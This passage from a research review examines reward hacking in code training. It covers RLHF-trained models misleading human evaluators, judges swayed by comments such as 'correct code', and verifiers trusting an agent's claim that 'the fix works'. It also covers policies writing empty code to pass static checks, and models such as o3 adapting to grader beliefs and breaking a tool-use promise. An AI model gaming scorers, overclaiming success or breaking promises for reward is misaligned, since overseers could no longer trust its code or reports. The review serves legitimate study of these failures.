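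The objections are milder for programming. The training code limited prompts and answers to 384 tokens each, enough for a few dozen short lines of Python, and cut off any prompt that was longer. Chandna and colleagues put the share of prompts affected at roughly 30% in one part of their analysis and about 35% in another. A model that doesn't see the end of a problem may miss the input format or one of the conditions, and they suggest it might then add branches to cover possible edge cases. They also suggest that the limit on answers rewards dense code, since a program that runs over the limit loses its ending and probably fails.

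Either effect could make programs harder to read without any pressure from human-like ratings. But Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model. They checked the starting model, which solved about 35% of the test problems, close to the original figure. In an earlier version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the programming effect.

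### The authors' reply

The same forum version includes a response from the original researchers, who don't accept that the setup was a mistake. They describe the work as a "model organism" study, in which researchers build a model with a particular fault in order to examine it. On this view, flaws in the reward were part of the design, but they didn't intend the model to mislead people, since they never instructed it to deceive, trained it on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception.

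They also defend the setup as realistic. They withheld the story to represent a rater with no time to read a long document. They point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do so. For programming, they say the flaw they imitated was people's limited time to write tests.

The reply is more convincing about programming than about the story questions. The paper describes the two-test reward and the pilot study behind it, so readers could judge how realistic the reward was. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward models had no access to them, even though it contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier experiments that induced bad behaviour on purpose. Readers had no way to know that most of the story questions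 couldn't be answered from what the model was shown.

Part of the reply also does not address the objection. If shortened inputs are common in practice, the experiment is more realistic, but the shortening could still have caused the result. If it did, a developer would need to fix the input limits rather than the ratings.

### What remains of the programming result

The most serious problem with the story experiment doesn't affect the programming experiment. A reward model can't recognise a correct answer without access to the story, whereas the programming reward was based on running each program and accurately recording whether it passed two tests. Most of the programming prompts were also complete, and the control run shows that the model could learn to write more correct programs when it was rewarded for doing so.

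The control run is also the best available evidence that the input and output limits weren't the main cause. Wen and colleagues report changing only the reward, so the limits were presumably the same in both runs. If so, the limits alone can't explain why false positives rose much more under one reward than under the other. The limits could still have contributed, for instance if a tight limit led a model rewarded for passing easy tests to abandon helper functions but didn't have that effect on a model rewarded for passing every test.

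The explanation for the programs' style is less certain. A length limit could plausibly discourage helper functions, since each one takes extra tokens to define and call, but it explains the rise in complexity less well, because branches take tokens too. In most of the examples that Wen and colleagues print, the trained model's program is longer than the starting model's, which is the opposite of what pressure to save space would produce. But a few selected examples aren't conclusive. The most useful comparison would be with programs from the control run, but the published account of that run covers correctness, approval and confidence, not readability.

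Training on two easy tests therefore probably made this model's wrong programs harder for these evaluators to catch. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only ten evaluators and one trained model. The evidence that such training leads to obscure code is weaker.

Even the accepted part applies more directly to test suites with few, easy tests than to preference judgments. Passing two easy tests is a poor basis for a reward, whether or not the tests resemble a rater's. Current recipes tend to use far more tests, such as Amazon's Rufus-Air, which has a limit of 50 per problem. The result extends to human ratings only if a reward model fitted to those ratings would miss the same errors as the two tests. The story experiments were supposed to provide evidence about learned reward models, but the critique questions them most seriously.

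Wen and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their findings. They studied algorithmic exercises, not engineering work on a large codebase, and didn't vary the evaluators' skill. They also asked evaluators for a single verdict on correctness, and suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have rerun the programming experiment and published the results. The trained model is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the title *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, so other researchers could check how often its programs reach the 384-token limit. To find out whether the limits caused the change in style, they would have to retrain the starting model with longer limits and the same two-test reward. If the new model's programs were easier to read but evaluators still accepted as many wrong ones, the easy tests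 would be the more likely cause of the false positives.

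## Tests of automatic scorers: does appearance move the score?

A researcher can have an LLM judge or a reward model score a program with a comment and, separately, the same program without it, then repeat the comparison across thousands of programs. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the comment. Studies of human raters have to show the different versions to different people, because someone who has judged one version will be influenced by it when judging another.

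### Adding the words "correct code"

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six language models as judges of code. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 beginner-level contest problems. Each problem had two human-written solutions, one correct and one that ran but gave wrong answers, for a total of 2,000. They deleted the original comments and then made six kinds of edit that didn't change what the programs did. The judges saw the task description and the code, reasoned step by step, and decided whether the solution was correct.

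| Edit | What the researchers changed | Usual effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | Added the comment "correct code" at the top | Higher, often by a lot |
| Authority | Added a comment implying that an expert wrote the code | Slightly higher for three of the judges |
| Renamed variables | Replaced each name with 24 random letters | Higher in 80% of cases |
| Reverse authority | Added a comment such as "I'm new to coding" | Lower in 95% of cases |
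| Misleading task | Added two or three comments that misdescribed the code | Lower in all cases but one |
| Illusory complexity | Added a function that nothing calls | No consistent direction |

The comment "correct code" cut GPT-4o's accuracy on wrong Python programs from 63.1% to 51.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 80.7% to 65.3%. The next table gives these results as the share of Python programs each judge accepted, so the columns for wrong programs show the false positive rate.

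| Judge | Correct, no comment | Correct, with comment | Wrong, no comment | Wrong, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

Each figure is based on 200 programs, so a change of two or three points could be due to chance. These changes are much larger, and they go in the same direction in the other languages.

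The comment made the judges more lenient towards all programs, but not clearly worse at telling correct ones from wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted correct programs 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones without the comment, and 43 points more often with it. The gap widened from 45 to 48 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 33 to 41 for Llama 3.1 70B. If every candidate had the comment, these judges would rank them about as well as before.

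The comment is a problem when only some candidates have it. Even then, all four judges accepted plain correct programs more often than wrong ones with the comment. The gap was large for GPT-4o (85% against 49%) but small for Llama 3.1 70B (49% against 42%), for which the two-word comment raised acceptance nearly as much as correctness did.

### Edits that lower the score

Misleading comments had the opposite effect. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs in their plain form, but only 59.8% after the researchers added comments describing some other task. It also rejected more of the wrong programs. Comments that misdescribe the code are a fault, but they should not affect a judgment of whether the program works. The larger models were no less affected than the smaller ones. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by an average of 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1.

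The effect of a comment on these judges' scores therefore depended on its content, and some comments lowered the score. Training a policy on such a judge's scores would discourage inaccurate comments and encourage flattering ones.

The effect of renaming variables is harder to explain. In a follow-up on Python programs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random one-letter names made the judge stricter, while longer ones made it more lenient, and the leniency increased with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge associates long names with sophistication, but note that people would probably find such names harder to read. Human raters therefore seem an unlikely source of a preference for `zhVMfD` over `total_sum`. At least some of a scorer's surface biases may not come from people, so finding one doesn't show that the scorer learned a human error.

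Unused functions had mixed effects. Adding one made GPT-4o stricter on Python programs and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient. Gemini accepted 36.5% of wrong programs with no unused functions, 50.3% with four and 53.4% with eight. Adding eight functions also made the programs more than five times as long, so the test can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from length bias, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge.

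They tried one remedy, which was to prompt Gemini to write test cases and judge the program against them. With this prompt, the comment "correct code" raised the false positive rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but it still raised the acceptance of correct programs almost as much as before. The prompt helped more against misleading comments, but it reduced accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.75%, because Gemini accepted only 63.8% of correct programs instead of 79.7%.

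This remedy changed only the prompt. A judge that writes a test but doesn't run it still has to predict what the program will return, and if it has misread the code, the prediction will probably be wrong. Most of the judges that Zhuo and colleagues tested on BigCodeArena votes improved when they received the results of running the programs.

### Newer judges

The judges in this experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one appears to have published a direct repeat of the six edits on judges from late 2026. Several studies from 2026 cover parts of the question.

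Current judges make far fewer mistakes on short programs than the four judges in the table above, which accepted between 17% and 37% of wrong Python programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed Python and Java programs from well-known benchmarks. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones.

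The two sets of programs differ, so comparing their results doesn't reliably measure progress. Models may have seen the benchmark exercises in training, and a bug planted in a known solution may be easier to find than a contestant's mistake. Farrag also made no surface edits. But if a judge almost always finds the bug, a comment has little chance of changing its verdict.

A second study suggests that judges are most easily swayed when the problem is hard. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether code contained security vulnerabilities. They left the code unchanged but varied the information around it, for instance by attributing the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. The gap between verdicts under the reassuring and alarming versions averaged 33.2% when they changed the wording of the task, 23.5%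 when they changed the result of a supposed earlier scan, and 18.4% when they changed the author. Verdicts were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible for vulnerabilities that a model could find only by working out what the code meant as for those with a recognisable pattern.

The models again became more or less lenient without becoming much better or worse at the task. Alarming information led them to flag both vulnerable and safe code more often, by nearly equal amounts, and they often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the vulnerability. The answer format limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning. Shahriar and colleagues also cite evidence that recent models resist deceptive comments inside code. If so, a current judge might ignore a comment saying "correct code" at the top of a program but still give weight to a statement about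 who wrote it.

Judges that compare two programs also respond to such cues. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept each pair of answers fixed and added one cue at a time to the judge's instructions. A distracting cue cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing the better set of tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. Across the experiments, cues raised accuracy when they pointed to the right answer and lowered it when they pointed to the wrong one. The open judges were small Qwen models, so their results may not apply to stronger models.

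### The agent's account of its own work

A coding agent, which works through a task in many steps, writes a running commentary along with its code, and a scorer may read both. The model controls what this commentary says, but it can't choose how a developer words the judge's instructions.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined how much a scorer uses the record of an agent's attempt. Their agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real issues from public software projects. Each attempt ended in a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The record contains the patch, the commands the agent ran, their output, and the thoughts it wrote between steps.

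The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model as a verifier, a type of scorer that predicts whether a patch is correct without running it. The training data consisted of about 5,700 records, half from successful attempts and half from failed ones. The verifier outputs YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of the two answers. For each problem, the system selects the highest-scoring of 26 patches, a method called best-of-n sampling.

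To find out which information mattered, the R2E-Gym researchers trained more verifiers, each on only part of the record. The table includes the version trained without the agent's thoughts, under the label used on the project page.

| What the verifier saw | Correct verdicts | Problems for which it chose a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| Full record and final patch | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
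| Final patch alone | 68.0% | 37.6% |

A single attempt by the agent solved 34.4% of the problems, and at least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4%. Given only the patch, the verifier therefore did little better than a single attempt. Jain and colleagues find this surprising, since the patch alone determines whether the problem is solved, and conclude that the verifier relies heavily on other features such as the agent's thoughts.

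The numbers support only part of that conclusion. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, most of the 3.8 points lost by removing everything except the patch. But it lowered the score for choosing patches by only 1.4 points, or about seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Most of the 5.2-point loss in choosing patches seems to come from removing the rest of the record, including the commands and their output. If the agent ran a script that reproduced the bug, and the script stopped failing after the edit, the output is real evidence that the patch works.

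The paper's example of a misleading record is more worrying. The verifier output YES for an incorrect patch to SymPy, a mathematics library. The two passages that received the most attention, a measure of how heavily the model weights each part of its input, were the agent's own statements. One listed its achievements, including that it had "ensured edge cases are handled", and the other began "Great! The fix works." This is a single chosen case, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage caused the output.

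An agent's commentary may also contain real evidence of whether its code works. An agent may write that a fix works because it has just seen a test pass, and one that has failed repeatedly may say so. The verifiers were trained on attempts with known outcomes, so they should have learned to ignore the agent's thoughts if those were worthless, and removing the thoughts should have made no difference. Accuracy fell when they were removed, which suggests that they were informative on average, even though they accompanied a wrong verdict in the SymPy case.

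A cleaner test of whether a verifier relies on the agent's thoughts would keep the patch and command output unchanged and rewrite only the thoughts to sound more or less confident. This is closer to what Moon and colleagues did with comments. The result would matter for training, because honest commentary is useful only while the agent has no incentive to change it. If a verifier's score became the reward, the agent would get the same credit for writing "the fix works" whether or not it had tested anything.

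In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) cite the R2E-Gym result as their reason for withholding the agent's record from scorers, which are given only the problem, the final patch and any checking materials. Their patch-only judge, GPT-5, chose among 16 patches per problem from Qwen3-32B. It picked a correct one for 37.1% of problems, compared with 22.6% for a random choice. This 14.5-point gain is much larger than the roughly 3 points that R2E-Gym's verifier gained from patches alone. The two studies used different agents and patches, but a more capable judge may also learn more from the code and so need the agent's record less.

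### Combining the verifier with tests

Jain and colleagues also chose patches by running the code. They trained another agent to write ten tests for each issue and run them. They ran the project's existing tests too, to exclude patches that broke something else. Choosing the patch that passed the most new tests solved 43.7% of the problems, about as many as the verifier did.

The tests had different weaknesses. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the best correct patch from the best incorrect one, so many patches tied. Some tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others contained errors that made even the correct patch fail. For a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

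The hybrid method first keeps the patches with the highest verifier scores. For each of these, it adds the verifier score, which is between 0 and 1, to the number of tests passed. One extra passed test therefore outweighs any difference in verifier scores, so the verifier score mainly breaks ties. This method chose a correct patch for 51.0% of the problems, about 41 more problems than the verifier alone. Combining the verifier with only the project's existing tests gave 47.4%, and skipping the initial cut gave 49.8%.

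The hybrid limits the effect of confident commentary. A claim that the fix works can help a patch get through the initial selection or win a tie, but it can't make a failing test pass. But the improvement doesn't show how much of the verifier's error came from commentary, because tests would also correct mistakes unrelated to commentary.

### Reward models and altered programs

Reward models fitted to preference pairs are closer to the scorers in the theory of overoptimisation. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested dozens of them on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. One program in each pair was better on one of five criteria, and the reward model was right if it scored that program higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers also trained their own models, Themis-RM, on more than 350,000 code preferences covering all five criteria.

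| Reward model | Correctness | Readability | Speed | Memory use | Security | Altered Python pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B | 89% | 66% | 61% | 66% | 73% | 56% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 88% | 75% | 67% | 77% | 78% | 54% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87% | 75% | 65% | 72% | 75% | 58% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87% | 73% | 61% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74% | 46% | 58% | 40% | 50% | 65% |
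| Themis-RM-32B | 94% | 88% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 83% |

Every existing model in the table was more accurate on correctness than on readability. This is only weak evidence against the idea that reward models favour attractive code over working code, because most of the correctness pairs consist of a buggy program and its corrected version, which look much the same. A reward model with a strong preference for comments could still do well on these pairs, since the preference would raise both programs' scores equally.

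The models judged correctness worst on less familiar code. Most did much worse on bug fixes from GitHub than on solutions to contest problems. They also did poorly on MBPP+Fix (Hard), where the worse program passes most of its tests but not all. Only the larger Themis models and a few others could reliably tell the two programs apart. Paul and colleagues found that HumanEvalPack, an older set of exercises with planted bugs, had become too easy to be informative.

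Neither result is conclusive. The benchmark contains only 37 pairs from MBPP+Fix (Hard). In the GitHub pairs, the later version is labelled as better because developers merged it and several language models agreed on its purpose, but neither version was run to check the label. Some of the reward models' apparent errors could therefore be labelling errors. Farrag found 79 defective programs among benchmark solutions that had already passed an audit.

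After the general preference training that all their models received, Paul and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model only on readability preferences. It scored the correct program higher in 77% of the correctness pairs. Some of this ability probably came from the general training, but some may also reflect a real association between readable and correct code in the data. Such an association can bias a reward model even when the raters make no mistakes.

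The last column of the table comes from a harder test. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) edited incorrect solutions to contest problems to look better and correct ones to look worse, so appearance was always misleading. They based the edits partly on those of Moon and colleagues, so this is the closest available repeat of that experiment, though it tests reward models instead of prompted judges.

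On these pairs, the general-purpose models Nemotron, Athene and Skywork scored only slightly above chance. The edits may have misled them, or they may have been unable to judge contest solutions in the first place. Paul and colleagues don't report scores for the same pairs without the edits, but another of their tests helps to separate these explanations. They asked each model to rank 40 unedited solutions to contest problems from the same source and measured how well it placed fully correct ones in the top ten. Athene scored only 29% on the Python solutions, so it may be poor at ranking contest code even without misleading edits.

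Skywork scored 91% on the unedited Python solutions, close to the 96% scored by CodeScaler, the reward model that Zhu and colleagues trained on pairs labelled by tests. The two models are also almost equally accurate on ordinary correctness pairs. On the altered pairs, however, Skywork scored 58% and CodeScaler 75%. The edits are the most likely reason for the wider gap, so a reward model can look reliable on ordinary pairs and still give substantial weight to appearance.

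Within the Themis family, accuracy on altered Python pairs rose with model size, from 53% for the smallest model to 83% for the largest. The largest still scored the wrong program higher in about one pair in six.

### Whether training would exploit the bias

A shift in scores allows a rough estimate of the incentive it creates. Suppose that 60% of a policy's Python programs are correct, that GPT-4o accepts correct and incorrect programs at the rates Moon and colleagues measured, and that training rewards the policy for each accepted program. GPT-4o would accept 65.6% of the programs without the comment "correct code" and 74.9% if the policy added the comment to all of them. To gain as much by writing better code, the policy would have to raise its share of correct programs from 60% to about 80%.

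Adding the comment is the easier way to raise the score, so training would probably favour it if the policy ever produced it. Once every program had the comment, GPT-4o would accept 92.2% of correct programs and 49.0% of wrong ones, so the reward for getting a program right would be almost as large as before. The policy would learn a useless habit and get a misleadingly high score, but its code wouldn't necessarily fail more often. Failures would be more likely to increase if the favoured feature made programs harder to get right, or if a limited amount of training went into polishing their appearance.

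A model can't be rewarded for writing the words "correct code" if it never writes them. Coding assistants much more often write docstrings and claim to have handled every edge case, but none of the six edits tested the effect of either.

Tests like these can also underestimate the risk. An edit such as adding unused functions may show no clear effect when scores are averaged over several judges, but a policy usually trains against one scorer. Training with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge would reward adding such functions, while training with GPT-4o would penalise it. Researchers also chose these edits in advance, whereas training would reinforce whatever features the scorer overvalued, including some that nobody had thought to test.

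## Training runs that compare rewards for code

A biased scorer doesn't necessarily produce a worse assistant. The most direct way to check is to train copies of one model on the same problems under different rewards, then run each copy's programs on tests it never trained on. If a reward makes the model worse at writing working code, the trained copy should solve fewer problems than the starting model, or at least fewer than a copy trained on a better reward. Wen and colleagues compared a reward based on two easy tests with one based on a full set. Others have compared tests with reward models, style checkers and simple counts of length.

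### One model, four rewards

Zhu and colleagues compared rewards for code in February 2026, when they introduced their reward model CodeScaler. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. Each run used group-based training with eight answers per problem. One run rewarded programs for passing every test. The others used scores from Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, from AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code, and from CodeScaler as rewards. They repeated the runs with a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks.

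| Training reward | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| Skywork | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Training on Skywork's scores improved the 8B model about a third as much as training on tests did. It still improved both models on all four benchmarks, so this is at most a weak failure.

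CodeScaler did better than the tests, probably because its scores are graded. If all eight answers to a hard problem fail, tests score them all 0 and the model being trained learns nothing from that problem, but a reward model can still rank the failures. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error, so CodeScaler's 1.55-point lead on the 8B model is less certain than Skywork's 7.68-point deficit.

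### How much the labels mattered

CodeScaler began as a copy of Skywork. Zhu and colleagues trained it further on 52,574 preference pairs taken from an earlier run on the same problems and labelled by tests. They added pairs in which the rejected program solved a different problem, so that a policy couldn't earn a high score with good code for the wrong task.

The CodeScaler run had two safeguards that the Skywork run lacked. The first substituted an empty answer for any program that didn't parse, because a reward model can give a high score to plausible code with broken syntax. The second gave these empty answers a reward of 0 and converted every other score z to ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. A valid program with a raw score of −2 receives 0.13, so it scores higher than an invalid one. Early in training, 30% to 37% of the answers were invalid.

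A further run separates the effect of the safeguards from that of the labels. Training on Skywork's scores with both safeguards in place raised the average from 29.33 to 32.0, and replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised it to 38.56. The safeguards therefore account for 2.7 points of the original gap, and the reward model's extra training accounts for 6.6.

That training changed the source of the labels, and it also made the reward model familiar with these problems and with the policy's own programs. But unfamiliarity probably doesn't fully explain why Skywork did worse. In tests by Paul and colleagues, Skywork ranked unedited Python contest solutions nearly as well as CodeScaler did, but fell much further behind when the code's appearance was misleading. Skywork's deficit can't be attributed specifically to human raters either, because its developers combined human and AI judgments.

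Labels from tests also vary in quality. When Zhu and colleagues built a version of CodeScaler from problems with machine-written tests, the policy trained on its scores scored 0.7 points lower on LiveCodeBench, 2.6 lower on CodeContests and 4.4 lower on Codeforces. Another version used the verified tests but counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of them. That lowered the average score by only 0.6 points.

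How well a reward model chose programs was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. A 1.7-billion-parameter version of CodeScaler was worse than Skywork at picking the best of eight programs (38.2% correct against 41.2%). Yet the policy trained on CodeScaler's scores averaged 35.4, higher than the policy trained on Skywork's scores, even with the safeguards. Best-of-eight sampling tests a reward model only on programs that the policy already writes, while training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

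### A collapse in the larger run

Zhu and colleagues then added 20,000 problems that were written by GPT-4o and had no tests, and trained the 8B model again on all 44,000. With Skywork's scores, the answers rapidly grew longer, the reward fell sharply and training collapsed. The best version saved before the collapse averaged 30.98. With AceCodeRM's scores, training didn't collapse, but performance declined steadily, and the reported average was 32.43. Both averages are above the starting model's 24.96. With CodeScaler's scores, the average reached 39.60.

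The reward also fell during the collapse, so the policy can't have been successfully exploiting Skywork's errors by then, as it would in standard overoptimisation. A length bias might have started the growth in answer length, but the falling reward points to unstable training. The decline with AceCodeRM would be closer to standard overoptimisation if its reward was still rising.

CodeScaler showed neither problem. When the researchers extended its original run from 250 to 650 training steps, its score and the share of correct programs both kept rising.

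### Long programs among CodeScaler's mistakes

Training on CodeScaler worked well even though CodeScaler made many mistakes. It scored the correct program higher in 87.9% of pairs from the training run, and the program it scored highest in each group was correct about 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 groups in which the highest-scored program was wrong and 166 in which the lowest-scored program was right.

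Among the programs with the top score, the wrong ones were 28% longer than the right ones, contained 37% more algorithmic keywords, and came with 38% longer reasoning. Among the answers with the lowest scores, the correct ones were half as long as the incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that CodeScaler partly relies on length and keywords as signs of quality, and undervalues concise solutions.

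Differences between problems could produce the same pattern. Each group has only one top-scored program, so the top-scored programs that are wrong come from different groups than those that are right, and mostly from different problems. Hard problems need longer programs and also lead to more failures. Similarly, a correct program is most likely to come last on an easy problem, where short answers suffice. Comparing programs for the same problem would avoid this.

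The paper gives one such example. The task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all the black balls (1) to the right of the white ones (0). A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.9. An incorrect program of 661 characters, with a comment at almost every step, counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left, so it returns 0 instead of 2 for `100`. It scored 7.5. This is a selected case, but the difficulty of the problem can't explain the difference in scores, because both programs attempt the same problem.

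If the bias is real, CodeScaler could have inherited it from Skywork, or learned it from the new pairs if longer programs passed their tests more often. Either way, the policy trained on CodeScaler's scores wrote more correct programs than the one trained on tests, so training on a scorer with a measurable bias can still lead to better code.

### Rewards that check only the source code

The clearest harm comes from rewards that ignore whether the code works. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for programs whose source code passed an automatic check. In early experiments on a security dataset, the model learned to write empty code or bare comments, which gave the checker nothing to flag. The researchers don't report how often this happened. They later compared this kind of reward with one based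 on tests.

One comparison used MyPy, a tool that checks for missing type annotations, mismatched types and similar faults without running the program. Annotations don't normally change what a Python program computes, so they are a surface feature, but a type mismatch can be a real error. The table gives results on 519 held-out programming problems.

| Training reward | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: passes MyPy | 7B: passes tests | 7B: passes MyPy |
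|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

When MyPy was the only reward, the smallest model's code passed the check almost every time, but the model solved only 23 problems, down from 102. Larger models lost far less, with the 7B model dropping 2.5 points and a 3B model 3.3. Adding the MyPy reward to a reward for passing tests didn't reduce correctness for the 7B model and appears to have helped the smallest.

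Training on tests alone caused a different problem by making database code less secure. On tasks that involve database queries, the share of the 7B model's programs that worked rose from 65% to 87%, but the share that passed a check for SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers insert their own database commands, fell from 88% to 6%. With both rewards, 86% of the programs worked and all of them passed the check. Developers therefore have good reason to reward qualities that ordinary tests miss, as long as they keep tests as part of the reward.

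These results are weaker evidence about human ratings, because a person would notice an empty file. A model trained on people's judgments would need a subtler way to make its code look good.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each run used 1,438 hard problems. Two of the models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which fill in a masked answer over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the paper's five benchmark scores.

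| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Format: the answer contains code | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax: the code parses | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Static checking: the code's Pylint score | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
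| Execution: share of tests passed | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Pylint, like MyPy, examines code without running it. Its score covers likely errors, such as undefined names, along with style and unused code. As a reward, it matched or beat execution on three of the four models, which suggests that tests aren't the only reward that can improve code. It also didn't push the models towards writing empty programs. The models' size may have helped prevent this, since the larger models in Yao and colleagues' experiments lost little correctness. The KL penalty may also have helped.

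Most of the differences are too small to rank the rewards, since each figure comes from a single run and no reward changed the average of either conventional model by more than 1.6 points. DiffuCoder's large drop under the syntax reward is less likely to be chance, because it appeared on all five benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models are more prone to exploit a narrow reward that is easy to satisfy.

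They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder on easier problems. With Pylint as the reward, its score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, was 88.4% after training on easy problems, 87.2% after medium ones and 85.4% after hard ones. This may be because clean-looking solutions to hard problems are more often wrong, which makes tidiness a worse guide to correctness. However, DiffuCoder didn't follow this pattern, and Qwen2.5-Coder's total decline was about five exercises. The benchmarks also don't measure whether the code is easy to build on. SlopCodeBench examines this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs.

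Choosing among a model's samples by a quality score can also reduce correctness, even without any training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) used best-of-n sampling with a ranking weighted towards static analysis. As the number of samples grew, maintainability warnings kept falling, but for two Gemma models, fewer of the chosen programs passed the hidden tests of HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. This resembles the best-of-n decline in the theory of overoptimisation. However, the models had probably seen HumanEval+ in training, and the same method improved the larger model's correctness on newer problems from LiveCodeBench.

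Kadam's review of 628 studies on improving generated code suggests that losses in correctness are easy to miss. Nearly three in ten of the results that reported a gain in the targeted quality included no figure for correctness.

### Models that write for the grader

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a style spreads because answers that happened to use it scored well. A capable model might also form a belief about what the grader likes and write accordingly. To test for this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders and measured how the models' coding style changed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, July 2026).

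The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one set, an automatic grader gives higher scores to a model's code when it follows one style, but users prefer the opposite style. In the other set, the two styles are swapped. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies coding tasks. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

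The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often their programs use a style. If 90% of programs use it when the grader prefers it and 20% do when users prefer it, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. Opposing the two preferences matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

The style choices had no correct answer and were between compact list comprehensions and explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. The researchers also put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On short Python tasks, the average gap for list comprehensions was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b. It was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by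 editing the tests. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap was 2 points before such training and 15 after it.

Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and all three styles, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some of the other evaluations.

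The same method affected honesty in a coding task where the model had to promise not to use a file-editing tool. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

These results suggest another way surface features could spread. A model that guesses its grader likes comments such as "correct code" might write one even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. The choice to catch errors also resembles the swallowed exceptions discussed earlier.

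The evidence shows a tendency whose strength varies widely. Before the reward-hacking training, Kimi K2.5 gave the grader almost no special weight. The style experiments didn't measure harm, since a program works equally well with single or double quotation marks. Because the researchers implanted the beliefs, the gaps don't show how often models form accurate beliefs about real graders or act on them.

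### Earlier experiments with length and comments

Before these studies of code, researchers had shown how far a single surface feature could account for the apparent benefits of preference training. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B models on web questions, technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, and conversations. In some runs they replaced the learned reward model with a formula based only on length:

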